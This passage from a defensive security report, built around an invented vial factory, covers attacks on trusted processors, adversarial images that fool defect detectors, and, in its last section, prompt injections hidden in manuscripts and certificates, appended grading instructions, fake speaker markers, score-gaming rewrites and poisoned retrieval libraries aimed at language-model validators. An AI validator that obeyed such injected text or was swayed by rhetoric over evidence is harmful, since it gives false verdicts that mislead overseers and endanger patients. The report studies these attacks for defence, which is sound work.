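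Under the last clause, people who have had access to the test data should not train or tune the same model. If a firm is too small to arrange this, the draft allows a person who may have seen the test data to work on the model only together with a colleague who hasn't. This is a weaker safeguard than separation. The colleague can notice the person copying test files into the training folder, but can't notice them choosing training pictures because they remember that the test set contains eight neck cracks.

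The second inspector, who independently relabels the test set, has to see the pictures. Under these rules, that inspector can't work on the model afterwards or belong to the firm that labels the training data.

### Secure processors and the attacks on them

A computer normally has to decrypt data before processing it. If the factory trains its model on a rented cloud server, the pictures are unencrypted in the server's memory, where the cloud company's administrators, or an intruder with their access, could read them.

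Secure processors, or trusted execution environments, are meant to close this gap. The processor encrypts the memory that a customer's program uses and prevents other software on the machine from accessing it. That includes the hypervisor, which the cloud company uses to run its customers' virtual machines. The processor also signs a report of which program is running, a step called attestation. The factory checks the report before sending the key that decrypts its pictures. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has one for its graphics processors.

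In 2025 researchers broke these protections by placing a cheap, small circuit board, called an interposer, between the memory modules and the rest of the computer. KU Leuven announced one such attack, Battering RAM, whose interposer cost less than €50. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, were specific to an older generation of Intel server processors with DDR4 memory.

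Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the problem to current DDR5 servers with equipment they built for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The processors' memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. By watching these values go past, they could build a dictionary of what each one meant and work out a secret key piece by piece. They extracted the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's reports, and could then sign a false report for a machine with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer.

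The chip makers don't promise that these products will stop physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. The cause lies in the processor's encryption hardware, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated a software update can't change it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix in 2026 as unrealistic.

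*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, to block selected writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption hides memory contents but doesn't prove that they are up to date. On Intel TDX, the researchers could forge attestation reports and, in the default mode, read a victim's memory. An attacker needs brief physical access to the server once, to install the device, and control of the server's software.

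The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks, published in November, that needed no added hardware on the memory bus. Mior interferes with AMD's protection while the server starts up, and lets the attacker read and change protected memory or forge a report. It worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor the team tested, but it requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the machine. Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor and recovers data left behind in the processor. The team used it to obtain a disk-encryption key, after altering the test machine to pause at the right moment. AMD has issued fixes for both, but planned to send server makers the firmware for Mior only in December, so some servers will remain exposed for a while.

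Attestation can also fail without anyone breaking a processor, because it proves what software a machine runs but not which machine the customer is connected to. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar showed that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine while the customer checked a valid report from a genuine one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

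Secure processors are still useful against an intruder who gets into the cloud company's ordinary software, or another customer on the same server. They are much weaker against the cloud company itself or a technician who can open the machine, so the machine's location still matters. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or release secrets only to a list of known processors. A factory with 20,000 pictures could more simply train the model on its own computer in a locked room.

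Software can also use homomorphic encryption to compute on data without decrypting it. This removes the need to trust the processor, but it is usually too slow for training image models.

### Training without pooling the data

Federated learning avoids collecting all the data in one place. For example, three drug makers that use the same type of vial can send a coordinator their model updates instead of their pictures, so no single theft exposes everybody's pictures.

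The updates can reveal a company's training pictures, because they are calculated from those pictures, and researchers have reconstructed training examples from such updates. NSA therefore recommends adding secure multi-party computation, which here lets the coordinator learn the combined update without seeing any single company's update. This makes poisoning harder to catch, because it hides a dishonest participant's update as well as its pictures. Companies may accept that risk if they trust each other's honesty more than each other's security, but a factory that suspects its partners of tampering should not.

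### Differential privacy

These controls restrict who can see the data, but the trained model may still reveal some of it. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the model, whatever method they use.

The definition compares two versions of the training data that differ in one record. A training method is differentially private if, for every possible set of outcomes,

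P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

Here e is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values being stronger, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. To apply this to membership inference, take the outcome to be "the attacker decides that the record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of that decision is the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. So

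true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the attacker can identify at most 2.7% of the training records with ε = 1. The limit rises to 7.4% with ε = 2 and 55% with ε = 4. With ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and therefore sets no limit. The factory can't judge how much protection a vendor's "differential privacy" provides unless the vendor states ε.

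The usual method of differentially private training limits how far any one example can change the model at each step, then adds random noise. Jebreel and Sánchez regard the privacy guarantee as meaningful when ε is 1 or less, but note that the noise makes models less accurate and that training takes much more computing. Accuracy probably drops most for rare defects, because the model has to learn to recognise a neck crack from four pictures and the method limits the influence of each.

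Ordinary measures against overfitting can protect training data nearly as well as differential privacy, without that drawback. In the best case in Jebreel and Sánchez's comparison, LiRA identified 0.52% of training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is a ratio of about 5.2, the highest that differential privacy with ε = 1.65 would allow. But this result comes from one attack on one set of photographs, while differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

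The differential privacy guarantee applies to one record, so a patient's protection depends on what counts as a record. If a hospital contributes ten scans of the same patient and the method protects each scan with ε = 1, the guarantee for the patient weakens to ε = 10, which is too weak to be useful. To protect the patient, the developers have to limit the combined influence of all ten scans.

The loss of accuracy may be worth accepting when many outsiders will use a validator trained on patients' data. The vial factory has little reason to accept it. Its pictures contain no personal data, its model passed by only half a percentage point, and the noise would not protect the picture files from a contractor who copies them.

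## Making image and sensor validators resist crafted inputs

Even with clean training data, an untampered test result and an approved threshold, a validator can accept a cracked vial if somebody has crafted the picture or the vial to mislead it. Such an attack exploits how the model turns a picture into a score, without changing the model file.

### Why a small change can reverse a decision

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. Each value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. In a hypothetical, very simple model, each value affects the anomaly score separately, and moving one value across its full range changes the score by 0.001, upwards for some values and downwards for others. If a picture of a cracked vial scores 3 and the threshold is 1, an attacker needs to lower the score by 2.

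Suppose the attacker changes every value by 8 steps, about 3% of the range, always in the direction that lowers the score. The drop is

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

and the line accepts the vial. If the changes had the same size but random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail on a crafted pattern that looks no worse to a person.

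Real models are more complicated, but for small changes they often behave roughly like this one. An attacker who has the model file can calculate which direction helps for each value, make a small change and calculate again. The search is for

largest drop in score = max [S(x) − S(x + δ)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original picture, S is the anomaly score, δ is the full set of changes, δᵢ is the change to the i-th value, and ε is the limit on each change (8/255 in the example). "Max" means the largest result any permitted δ can produce.

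### How badly inspection models fail

In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) attacked ten existing anomaly detectors with this limit of 8/255 and measured each detector's AUROC. This is the percentage of pairs, each with one defective and one good item, in which the detector gives the defective item the higher anomaly score. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores 50.

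PatchCore detects defects using stored patches of normal images. On MVTec, a standard set of industrial images, an attack reduced its AUROC from 99.1 to 3.9, meaning that it ranked the good item as more suspicious than the defective one in about 96 of 100 pairs. The other nine detectors all scored below 14 under attack.

The result is so far below chance partly because the attack in the test raised the scores of good items as well as lowering those of defective ones. The filling contractor only needs to lower the scores of cracked vials. So 3.9 isn't a catch rate, and an attack on defective items alone would probably give a less extreme figure.

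Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, tested a detector that needs only a few good reference pictures of each product. It scores each patch of a new picture by its distance from the most similar reference patch. The most similar patch can change abruptly during an attack, which makes the attacker's calculations unreliable. Khan and Krawczyk got around this by training a small network to predict the distances and attacking that network instead. With four reference pictures per product, the detector's AUROC on MVTec fell from 97.5 to 25.8, so a scoring rule that makes the attacker's calculations unreliable is poor protection.

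### When an attacker would need a subtle change

In these experiments, the attacker knows the model and controls the pixels. Anyone who controls the pixels could often replace the picture of the cracked vial with one of a good vial. This requires no knowledge of the model and works just as well against a hardened one.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made the same objection to much of the research in this field. Researchers often used the example of a stop sign with a subtle pattern that misleads a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over is easier, needs no expertise and always works. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

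Their argument is convincing for most intruders on the vial line, but they accept that a subtle change can give an attacker deniability and delay discovery. Suppose a hospital returns a cracked vial and the factory looks up its picture. If an intruder substituted a picture of another vial, the picture shows no crack and the batch code or liquid level may not match, so the factory will start looking for an intruder. If the intruder altered the original subtly, the picture still shows the crack, and the factory will probably put the miss down to an ordinary model error. A subtle change also helps the attacker if people regularly compare a sample of stored pictures with the vials.

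A camera that signs and numbers its pictures stops both methods. The remaining attacks happen in front of the lens, where the contractor doing the filling has the advantage.

The contractor's mark can be visible as long as it looks as if it belongs on the vial, such as a pattern that resembles a batch code. The factory can make this harder by specifying exactly what print the vial may carry and using a simple comparison with the approved artwork to reject anything else. The comparison has to allow for slight variations in printing, and an attacker could try to hide a pattern within that tolerance.

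### Marks, objects and lighting

A printed pattern is harder to use than a digital one because it has to work after a camera captures it. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing flaws and sensor noise as the main difficulties. For the same reason, physical changes are often more conspicuous than digital ones, according to *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025).

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) measured some of these effects with a printed patch and a phone camera. The detector's precision score rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased from 0 to 9 metres, and the attack also weakened in brighter light. These results are less reassuring for a factory, where an inspection station keeps the distance and lighting the same for every vial. The contractor has to design a mark for only one set of conditions.

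Airport-style X-ray screening is a closer parallel, because the person being checked packs the bag. *X-Adv* (2023) describes physical objects designed to hide prohibited items from an X-ray detector. On a set of scans containing such objects, the detector's score for recognising prohibited items fell by as much as 60%, and adding more of the objects made recognition even harder.

An attacker can also alter the light instead of the object. Many ordinary cameras record a picture row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can put stripes across the picture. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used such stripes to make a model give an answer of their choice in up to 84% of attempts. However, *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023), a review of attacks that use light, reports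 that cameras often lose small changes, people notice large ones, and most of the equipment is hard to deploy.

Those obstacles matter less inside a closed inspection station, where nobody watches the light and a tampered lamp can stay in place for months. The factory can prevent the stripes by using a camera that exposes all rows at once. It can also restrict who replaces the lamps and check the light with a separate sensor.

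The attacker doesn't always need the model file. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs, designed without access to the internals of a commercial car's perception system, that consistently misled it on real roads. On the vial line, a contractor could train a substitute model on stolen pictures and use it to design a mark that misleads the real validator.

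*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a later study of commercial cars, found that the design of the whole system can matter more than the model. Many traffic-sign systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attempt to hide the sign fails if the system detects it even once. It also found that attack success rates measured on the model alone can differ by about 50 percentage points from those for the whole system.

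A vial line can use the same idea by photographing each vial from several sides and rejecting it if any picture looks defective. Suppose a mark misleads the model in 80% of pictures. With three pictures and independent results, it succeeds with

0.8³ ≈ 51%

of cracked vials. The results won't be fully independent, because the same mark and model are involved each time, so the true figure is probably between 51% and 80%. The rule also increases false rejects. If each picture of a good vial has a 1% chance of a false alarm, three pictures can raise the total to almost 3%.

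### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to the training data, with their correct labels. The developers look for the model settings θ that minimise

average over the training pictures of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The training program repeatedly finds a change to the picture that raises the loss a lot, then adjusts the model to lower the loss on the changed picture.

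This is difficult for detectors that learn only from good items, because they have no defective pictures to attack during training. PatchGuard creates them by finding the product in a picture of a good item and distorting a small rectangle on it. Because the exact location of each artificial defect is known, PatchGuard can train the model to find the defect both before and after an attack. Nafez and colleagues also added a training term that makes the model draw on more parts of the picture at once, so a change in one place has less influence.

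These are their AUROC results on MVTec.

| Detector | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 3.9 |
| PatchCore with adversarial training | 92.3 | 14.3 |
| GLASS, which also uses artificial defects, with adversarial training | 84.2 | 26.7 |
| PatchGuard without the extra training term | 89.3 | 60.7 |
| PatchGuard | 88.1 | 71.1 |

PatchGuard was trained against a 10-step attack and tested against a 1,000-step one. Several other attack methods lowered its score only slightly, to 69.2 at the lowest, so the improvement isn't limited to the attack used in training.

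The fall from 99.1 to 88.1 on unaltered pictures is much more serious than it looks. If the scores of good and defective vials follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 99.1 would have to reject about 10% of good vials to catch 98% of defective ones. At 88.1, it would have to reject about 65%. MVTec covers many different products, and a detector built for one type of vial should do better than either figure. But few factories would throw away so many good vials to guard against an attack that might never happen.

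Small differences between published results also mean little. When Khan and Krawczyk ran PatchGuard themselves, it scored 92.7 on unaltered pictures and 68.3 under attack.

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. PatchGuard's training attacks changed every value by a small amount, while a printed mark changes a few pixels by a large amount, so its score of 71.1 doesn't measure how well it would handle a marked vial. To protect against printed marks, the factory could print many different patterns on cracked vials, photograph them on the real line and add the pictures to the training data, labelled "defective". The model would then learn to flag cracked vials even when they have print on them, although a new pattern might still cause it to miss a crack.

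### Transforming the picture first

Another defence is to change each picture slightly, for example by compressing or smoothing it, before the model scores it. This may destroy an attacker's finely tuned pattern while leaving a crack visible. The factory can add this step without retraining the model, but has to repeat the validation because the step could also remove a hairline crack from the picture.

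*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with adversarial training, using 592 pictures of a shaver part and 3,564 of printed logos from Philips factories. The researchers assumed that the attacker could reach the camera or the servers. Attacks that used the model's internals sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy on the shaver parts but had only a slight effect on the logos in the simpler of two classification tasks. Adversarial training generally restored more accuracy than four kinds of input transformation. No defence worked well against every attack.

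Several attacks in that study could change each value by 0.3, almost ten times the limit of 8/255, and one could change it by the full range. Some of the altered pictures were visibly noisy, but this would matter only if a person looked at them.

*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning for Visual Inspection* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) reports on a related project that used pictures of babies' soothers. The model was 93% to 98% accurate before the attacks and below 30% accurate under three of the four. JPEG compression and two other transformations each restored accuracy to 98% against one of those three attacks, but every transformation failed against the other two. A factory that had tested only the attack these transformations worked against would have wrongly concluded that its model was protected.

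Khan and Krawczyk's detector cuts each picture into a fixed grid of patches, and an attacker fits the pattern to that grid. Their defence scores eight versions of the picture, most of them shifted by a few random pixels, and takes the median score for each patch. A small extra network then tries to restore the features that the attack has distorted. With four reference pictures, the defence raised the AUROC under attack from 25.8 to 76.2, and the AUROC on unaltered pictures stayed at about 97.7.

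Most of the improvement in ranking came from the extra network, which reached 78.4 by itself, compared with 53.7 for the shifts alone. Using both was better for locating the defect in the picture.

Khan and Krawczyk then tested an attacker who knew about the defence and designed the pattern to work across many random shifts. The AUROC fell to 67.1. This figure is more useful for a factory because a vendor's engineer would also know about the shifts. Khan and Krawczyk left changes to physical objects for future work.

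A separate model could also check for tampering before the validator scores the picture. *Machine Beats Machine* (Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 1,194 Philips shaver pictures. With one way of measuring the pictures, a program that groups similar items separated attacked pictures from unaltered ones with at most one error. However, the attacked pictures looked obviously different to people, and the team left subtler attacks as an open question. Two other models, trained on the correct labels, did barely better than chance on the same pictures. This is odd, so somebody should repeat the experiment before a factory relies on it.

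### A second sensor of another kind

A printed pattern that makes a camera model miss a cracked vial has no effect on a leak test, because the pattern doesn't seal the crack. A second sensor that measures a different physical property can therefore catch the vial without anyone having to predict the pattern.

Suppose the line adds a leak tester that catches 90% of cracked vials, and rejects a vial if either device does. If the camera model normally misses 1.5% of cracks and the two devices miss cracks independently, together they miss

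1.5% × 10% = 0.15%

If a mark hides every crack from the camera, the leak tester still catches 90% of them. The contractor would have to defeat the leak tester too, perhaps by temporarily sealing the cracks, which takes different skills and more work on each vial.

The main drawbacks are the expense and the loss of good vials. If the leak tester wrongly rejects 0.5% of good vials, the factory loses about 500 vials a day. The tester also doesn't detect particles, and checking the fill level requires another measurement, such as weight. The factory should choose the second sensor to detect the defects that would harm patients most.

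In 3D printing, an attacker who alters the printing instructions can weaken a part by changing its inner layers, so that it still passes visual inspection. *Multi-Modal Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Additive Manufacturing* (2021) describes a system that compares other sensor readings with the instructions. It detected sabotage of a gear and a wrench, and its overall accuracy on artificial attacks was 98.15%.

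*Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing* (2017) proposes measuring the current that drives a 3D printer's motors, using equipment with no connection to the printer's computers.

### Randomised smoothing

Researchers have broken many defences by designing better attacks. Randomised smoothing partly avoids this problem with a mathematical guarantee that covers every change up to a certain total size, whatever method the attacker uses.

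The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and uses the model's majority classification as the result. If the model classifies 99% of the copies as defective, a small change to the original can't change enough of those classifications to reverse the majority, because the random noise is much larger than the change.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large the change would have to be. For a choice between two classes, the verdict stays the same for any change smaller than

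R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the share of noisy copies that receive the majority verdict. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 99% it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25,

R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58

R limits the total (Euclidean) change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 8/255 gives a total of

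√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

or about 21 times the certified limit. If an attacker spreads the changes evenly, the guarantee covers only 0.58 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.0015 per value, less than half of one brightness step. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the same conversion, dividing the total limit by the square root of the number of values.

The guarantee doesn't cover a typical printed mark either. A mark of 20 by 20 pixels contains 1,200 values, and changing each by half its range gives a total of about 17.

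Adding more noise doesn't solve this. Certifying a total of 12.2 with 99% agreement would require a σ of about 5.2, five times the full brightness range, which would completely hide the vial. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that other kinds of noise have the same problem when the limit applies to each pixel value. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a large class of noise, the certifiable change per value shrinks as pictures get larger.

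Even moderate noise reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the model classified correctly and whose classification was guaranteed to stay the same under any alteration up to the stated total size.

| Noise (σ) | Ordinary accuracy | Total change | Certified accuracy |
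|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Choosing between "good" and "defective" is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, but noise hides a hairline crack more easily than it hides a dog or a car. The method also takes a lot of computing, because the software can only estimate p from a sample of copies. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99%, it needs about 690 copies, all with the same verdict. For 100,000 vials a day with one picture each, that makes about 69 million model runs a day.

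A certificate guarantees only that nearby pictures would get the same verdict, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. The picture may already have been attacked, and the verdict may be wrong. For example, a model that accepted every vial would earn a perfect certificate for every picture. Ordinary certificates are also unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, which can change many pixel values while hardly altering how the picture looks.

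Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable signal. A factory could send any vial whose picture has no certificate to a person or a second sensor. It should keep the certificates private, because an attacker could use them to learn how far a picture is from a different verdict.

Smoothing is more promising for sensors, which often produce far fewer values than a camera. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies it to a gas sensor, with the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses it for anomaly detection in series of measurements, where the validator produces a score instead of a class.

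Suppose a steriliser's validator uses 100 temperature readings, on a scale where 0 means 100 °C and 1 means 140 °C. A certificate for a total change of 0.58 covers a change of 0.58 ÷ √100 = 0.058 in every reading, or about 2.3 °C. If every reading changes by less than that, a certified "reject" can't become an "accept". The required noise is large, with a standard deviation of 10 °C, but a model that averages 100 readings can tolerate it. An attacker who replays readings of 121 °C while the chamber is at 115 °C changes every reading by 6 °C. The guarantee doesn't cover a change that large, so the factory still needs the independent pressure gauge.

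## Stopping crafted documents from misleading a language-model validator

Suppose the invented factory buys its glass vials from a supplier who sends a certificate with every delivery. A language model compares each certificate with a list of requirements and returns "accept" or "reject". Like the filling contractor, the supplier prepares the material that is used to check it.

### How a document can act as an instruction

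A program that adds up a column of numbers doesn't obey a sentence that somebody types into one of the cells. A language model might, because it receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a model that evaluates material as

verdict = P(X, C)

Here X is the material under review, C is the context (the instructions and criteria), and P is the model. X and C are separate in the formula, but the model reads them joined together and predicts what should come next. It is trained to follow instructions and can't reliably distinguish who wrote which part, so prompt injection works without a backdoor or any other tampering with the model.

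The supplier can also rewrite the certificate so that weak evidence sounds stronger, alter a figure, or get a false document into the model's reference library. Persuasive wording and false facts contain no instructions for a filter to find, so they need different defences.

### Hidden instructions in 18 manuscripts

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. The instructions were in white or microscopic text, which people overlook but software extracts along with the rest. Most asked for a favourable review or a recommendation to accept. Three laid out the whole review, including which minor faults to mention, so the result would have looked balanced.

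One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doubts this, because a trap doesn't need to favour the author, and all of these did.

The true number is probably higher, because Lin could search only public versions. Authors could hide an instruction in the copy they send to a conference and remove it before posting the paper. However, the manuscripts show only that authors tried to manipulate reviews. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 230 publications and institutional records, found limited evidence that such manipulation has changed official decisions.

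### What an added instruction does to a score

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (January 2026) tested an attack on a language-model grader, using essays from a trial of Estonia's national exam. They added the same one-sentence instruction to the end of 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays, which GPT-4.1 then graded on nine criteria worth up to three points each. The average score rose by 6.43 points out of 27, and individual gains ranged from 2 to 16. The grading prompt contained no protection, so the result shows how the attack affects a simple, undefended system.

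Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, ran a larger test with 30 questions, 100 real student answers to each, and five models. The attacker knew neither the questions nor the marking rules, and had to use the same added text everywhere. They tested three kinds of attack: instructions written by people, instructions refined by another model through trial and error, and 32 invented marking examples in which every answer received full marks.

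On average, the attacks raised the score in 56.9% of cases, counting any increase, however small, so this isn't the share of failing answers that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both kinds of instruction more than 90% of the time, but the invented examples often misled it. Examples are harder to recognise as an attack because they contain no command, and many grading systems use genuine examples to show the model how strict to be.

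### Why other tests found little effect

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, copied an instruction found in real preprints into two papers that a conference had rejected. GPT-4o reviewed each paper five times with the instruction and five times without it. The scores barely changed, and every review still listed weaknesses. The researchers then wrote stronger instructions.

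A lenient reviewer leaves an attacker little to gain, so it helps to compare each increase with the room that was left:

share of available room = (score with attack − score without) ÷ (10 − score without)

| Reviewer and papers | Source of the instruction | Score without | Score with | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rejected paper | Real preprints | 8.3 | 8.7 | 24% |
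| GPT-4o, another rejected paper | Real preprints | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, 26 rejected papers | The researchers | 7.93 | 9.79 | 90% |
| o3, two of these papers | The researchers | 6.40 | 9.39 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same two papers | The researchers, adapted for Gemini | 7.23 | 7.78 | 20% |

Leniency explains only part of the disagreement. GPT-4o could have raised the second paper's score by two points but left it unchanged, so it must have largely ignored the copied instruction. The stronger instructions included imitations of the markers that chat systems use to separate speakers' text. In a related attack on two papers, removing these imitations cut the success rate from at least 90% to 5% or less. A factory should therefore strip such markers from every document before passing it to the model.

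In the Estonian study, GPT-4.1 normally gave ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points, 9.2 below the maximum. The attack raised scores by an average of 6.43 points, about 70% of the possible gain. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that simple instructions could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models already accepted more than 95% of papers without them. A small increase under attack therefore doesn't show that a validator is useful, since one that accepts every certificate would show no increase at all.

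A factory shouldn't rely on careful wording of the reviewer's own prompt. Lin found that hidden instructions made no difference when the prompt explicitly asked for criticism, but Collu and colleagues got much the same result from GPT-4o across four differently worded prompts.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) reports the most reassuring result. Its grader, Qwen 2.5-72B, rejected more than 90% of attacks on a set of school science questions. However, the attack text replaced the student's answer, so the grader only had to detect that the question was unanswered. Li and colleagues added their text to real answers, which could earn marks themselves, and counted even a small score increase as a success. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The second test is more realistic for the factory, because a dishonest supplier would send a plausible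 certificate with something added, not a page containing only an instruction.

None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results suggest that newer models may resist plain instructions much better, but a factory should test the exact model and prompt it uses by adding attacks to its own documents.

### Rewriting the text and leaving the evidence alone

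Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) showed in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that an author can raise a paper's score from an AI reviewer without hidden text. They allowed an AI system to rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and similar passages, but not its data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. For up to eight rounds, the system used the AI reviewer's comments to plan changes and kept a new version only if the reviews improved. They tested this on over 500 recent preprints and counted an attack as successful if it raised the score by at least one point out of ten.

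| Reviewer | Original score | Score after rewriting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average success rate was 75.1% and the average gain was 1.21 points. Chance may account for some of this unless the researchers scored the winning version again with new reviews, because picking the best of several versions favors those that happened to get high scores.

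The reviewer criticised one paper for testing its method on only two data sets. The rewritten version described the same two data sets as complementary, and the reviewer then repeated that description as a strength and softened its criticism. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6, and the review no longer mentioned three of the six original weaknesses, although the authors had fixed none of them.

In 31.6% of the attack's rounds, the criticism became harsher, and papers with concrete gaps in their experiments rarely scored above 5.0 to 5.5. Some of the gain comes from ordinary editing. On a smaller set of papers, an AI system that revised the text in response to reviews, without trying to mislead, gained 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 for the full attack. Suppliers may revise a certificate just to make it clearer, so a factory can't treat every improved certificate as an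 attack.

Even small changes to a document can mislead a language-model validator. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that rewording only the abstract raised the rating for more than 60% of papers. Where the rating rose, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

This is likely because these models respond more to how an argument sounds than to whether the evidence supports it. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made 391 edits to published papers, each breaking a link between the evidence and a conclusion. These edits changed the automated reviewers' scores no more than harmless edits to the wording did.

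The same weakness could affect the factory. Suppose a supplier changes its furnace and has to test three batches of glass, but tests only two. A well-written report in which every number is true might call the two batches "representative of the full operating range", and the model might mark the requirement as met.

The rewriting attack also depends on feedback. A supplier who receives detailed reasons for each rejection and can resubmit without limit could run the same kind of search. Honest suppliers need reasons too, so the factory shouldn't withhold them altogether, but it can limit automatic resubmissions, for example by sending the third version of any document to a person.

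### Altered figures

Some validators also read charts and photographs. A figure can contain words that the model treats as an instruction, a crafted pattern like those that mislead image models, or a fabricated curve. Wang and colleagues cite PaperGuard, a benchmark of 1,136 papers in which changing only the figures shifted the AI reviewers' scores.

The factory can ask the supplier for the numbers behind each chart and redraw it with its own software. The model then receives only the new chart, without the crafted pattern or any words in the supplier's image. If the supplier also invented the numbers, the new chart will also be false, and only an independent measurement of the glass can expose that. Photographs can't be redrawn this way, so a person should examine any photograph that could decide the verdict.

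### False reference documents

A validator often needs information that isn't in the document under review, such as the current limit for metal dissolving out of the glass. In retrieval, the system searches a library for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who can add a document to that library can change the standard the certificate is checked against without altering the certificate itself.

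*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) examines false documents in a different field, AI systems that analyse software weaknesses. The study's library held 8,651 articles, and each false one took 30 to 60 minutes to write. The results depended mostly on whether the model could check the false claim against other information. When the source code contradicted the claim, the model rejected it. When only general knowledge could settle the matter, a newer model sometimes rejected a claim that an older one had accepted. When neither the code nor general knowledge could settle it, every tested model accepted the claim.

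In a test of 11 real software weaknesses, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous ones. It accepted false claims about seven of the eight that became public after its training data ended. A better model therefore helps only where it knows something relevant. The factory would be most at risk with a new type of glass that only the supplier has described.

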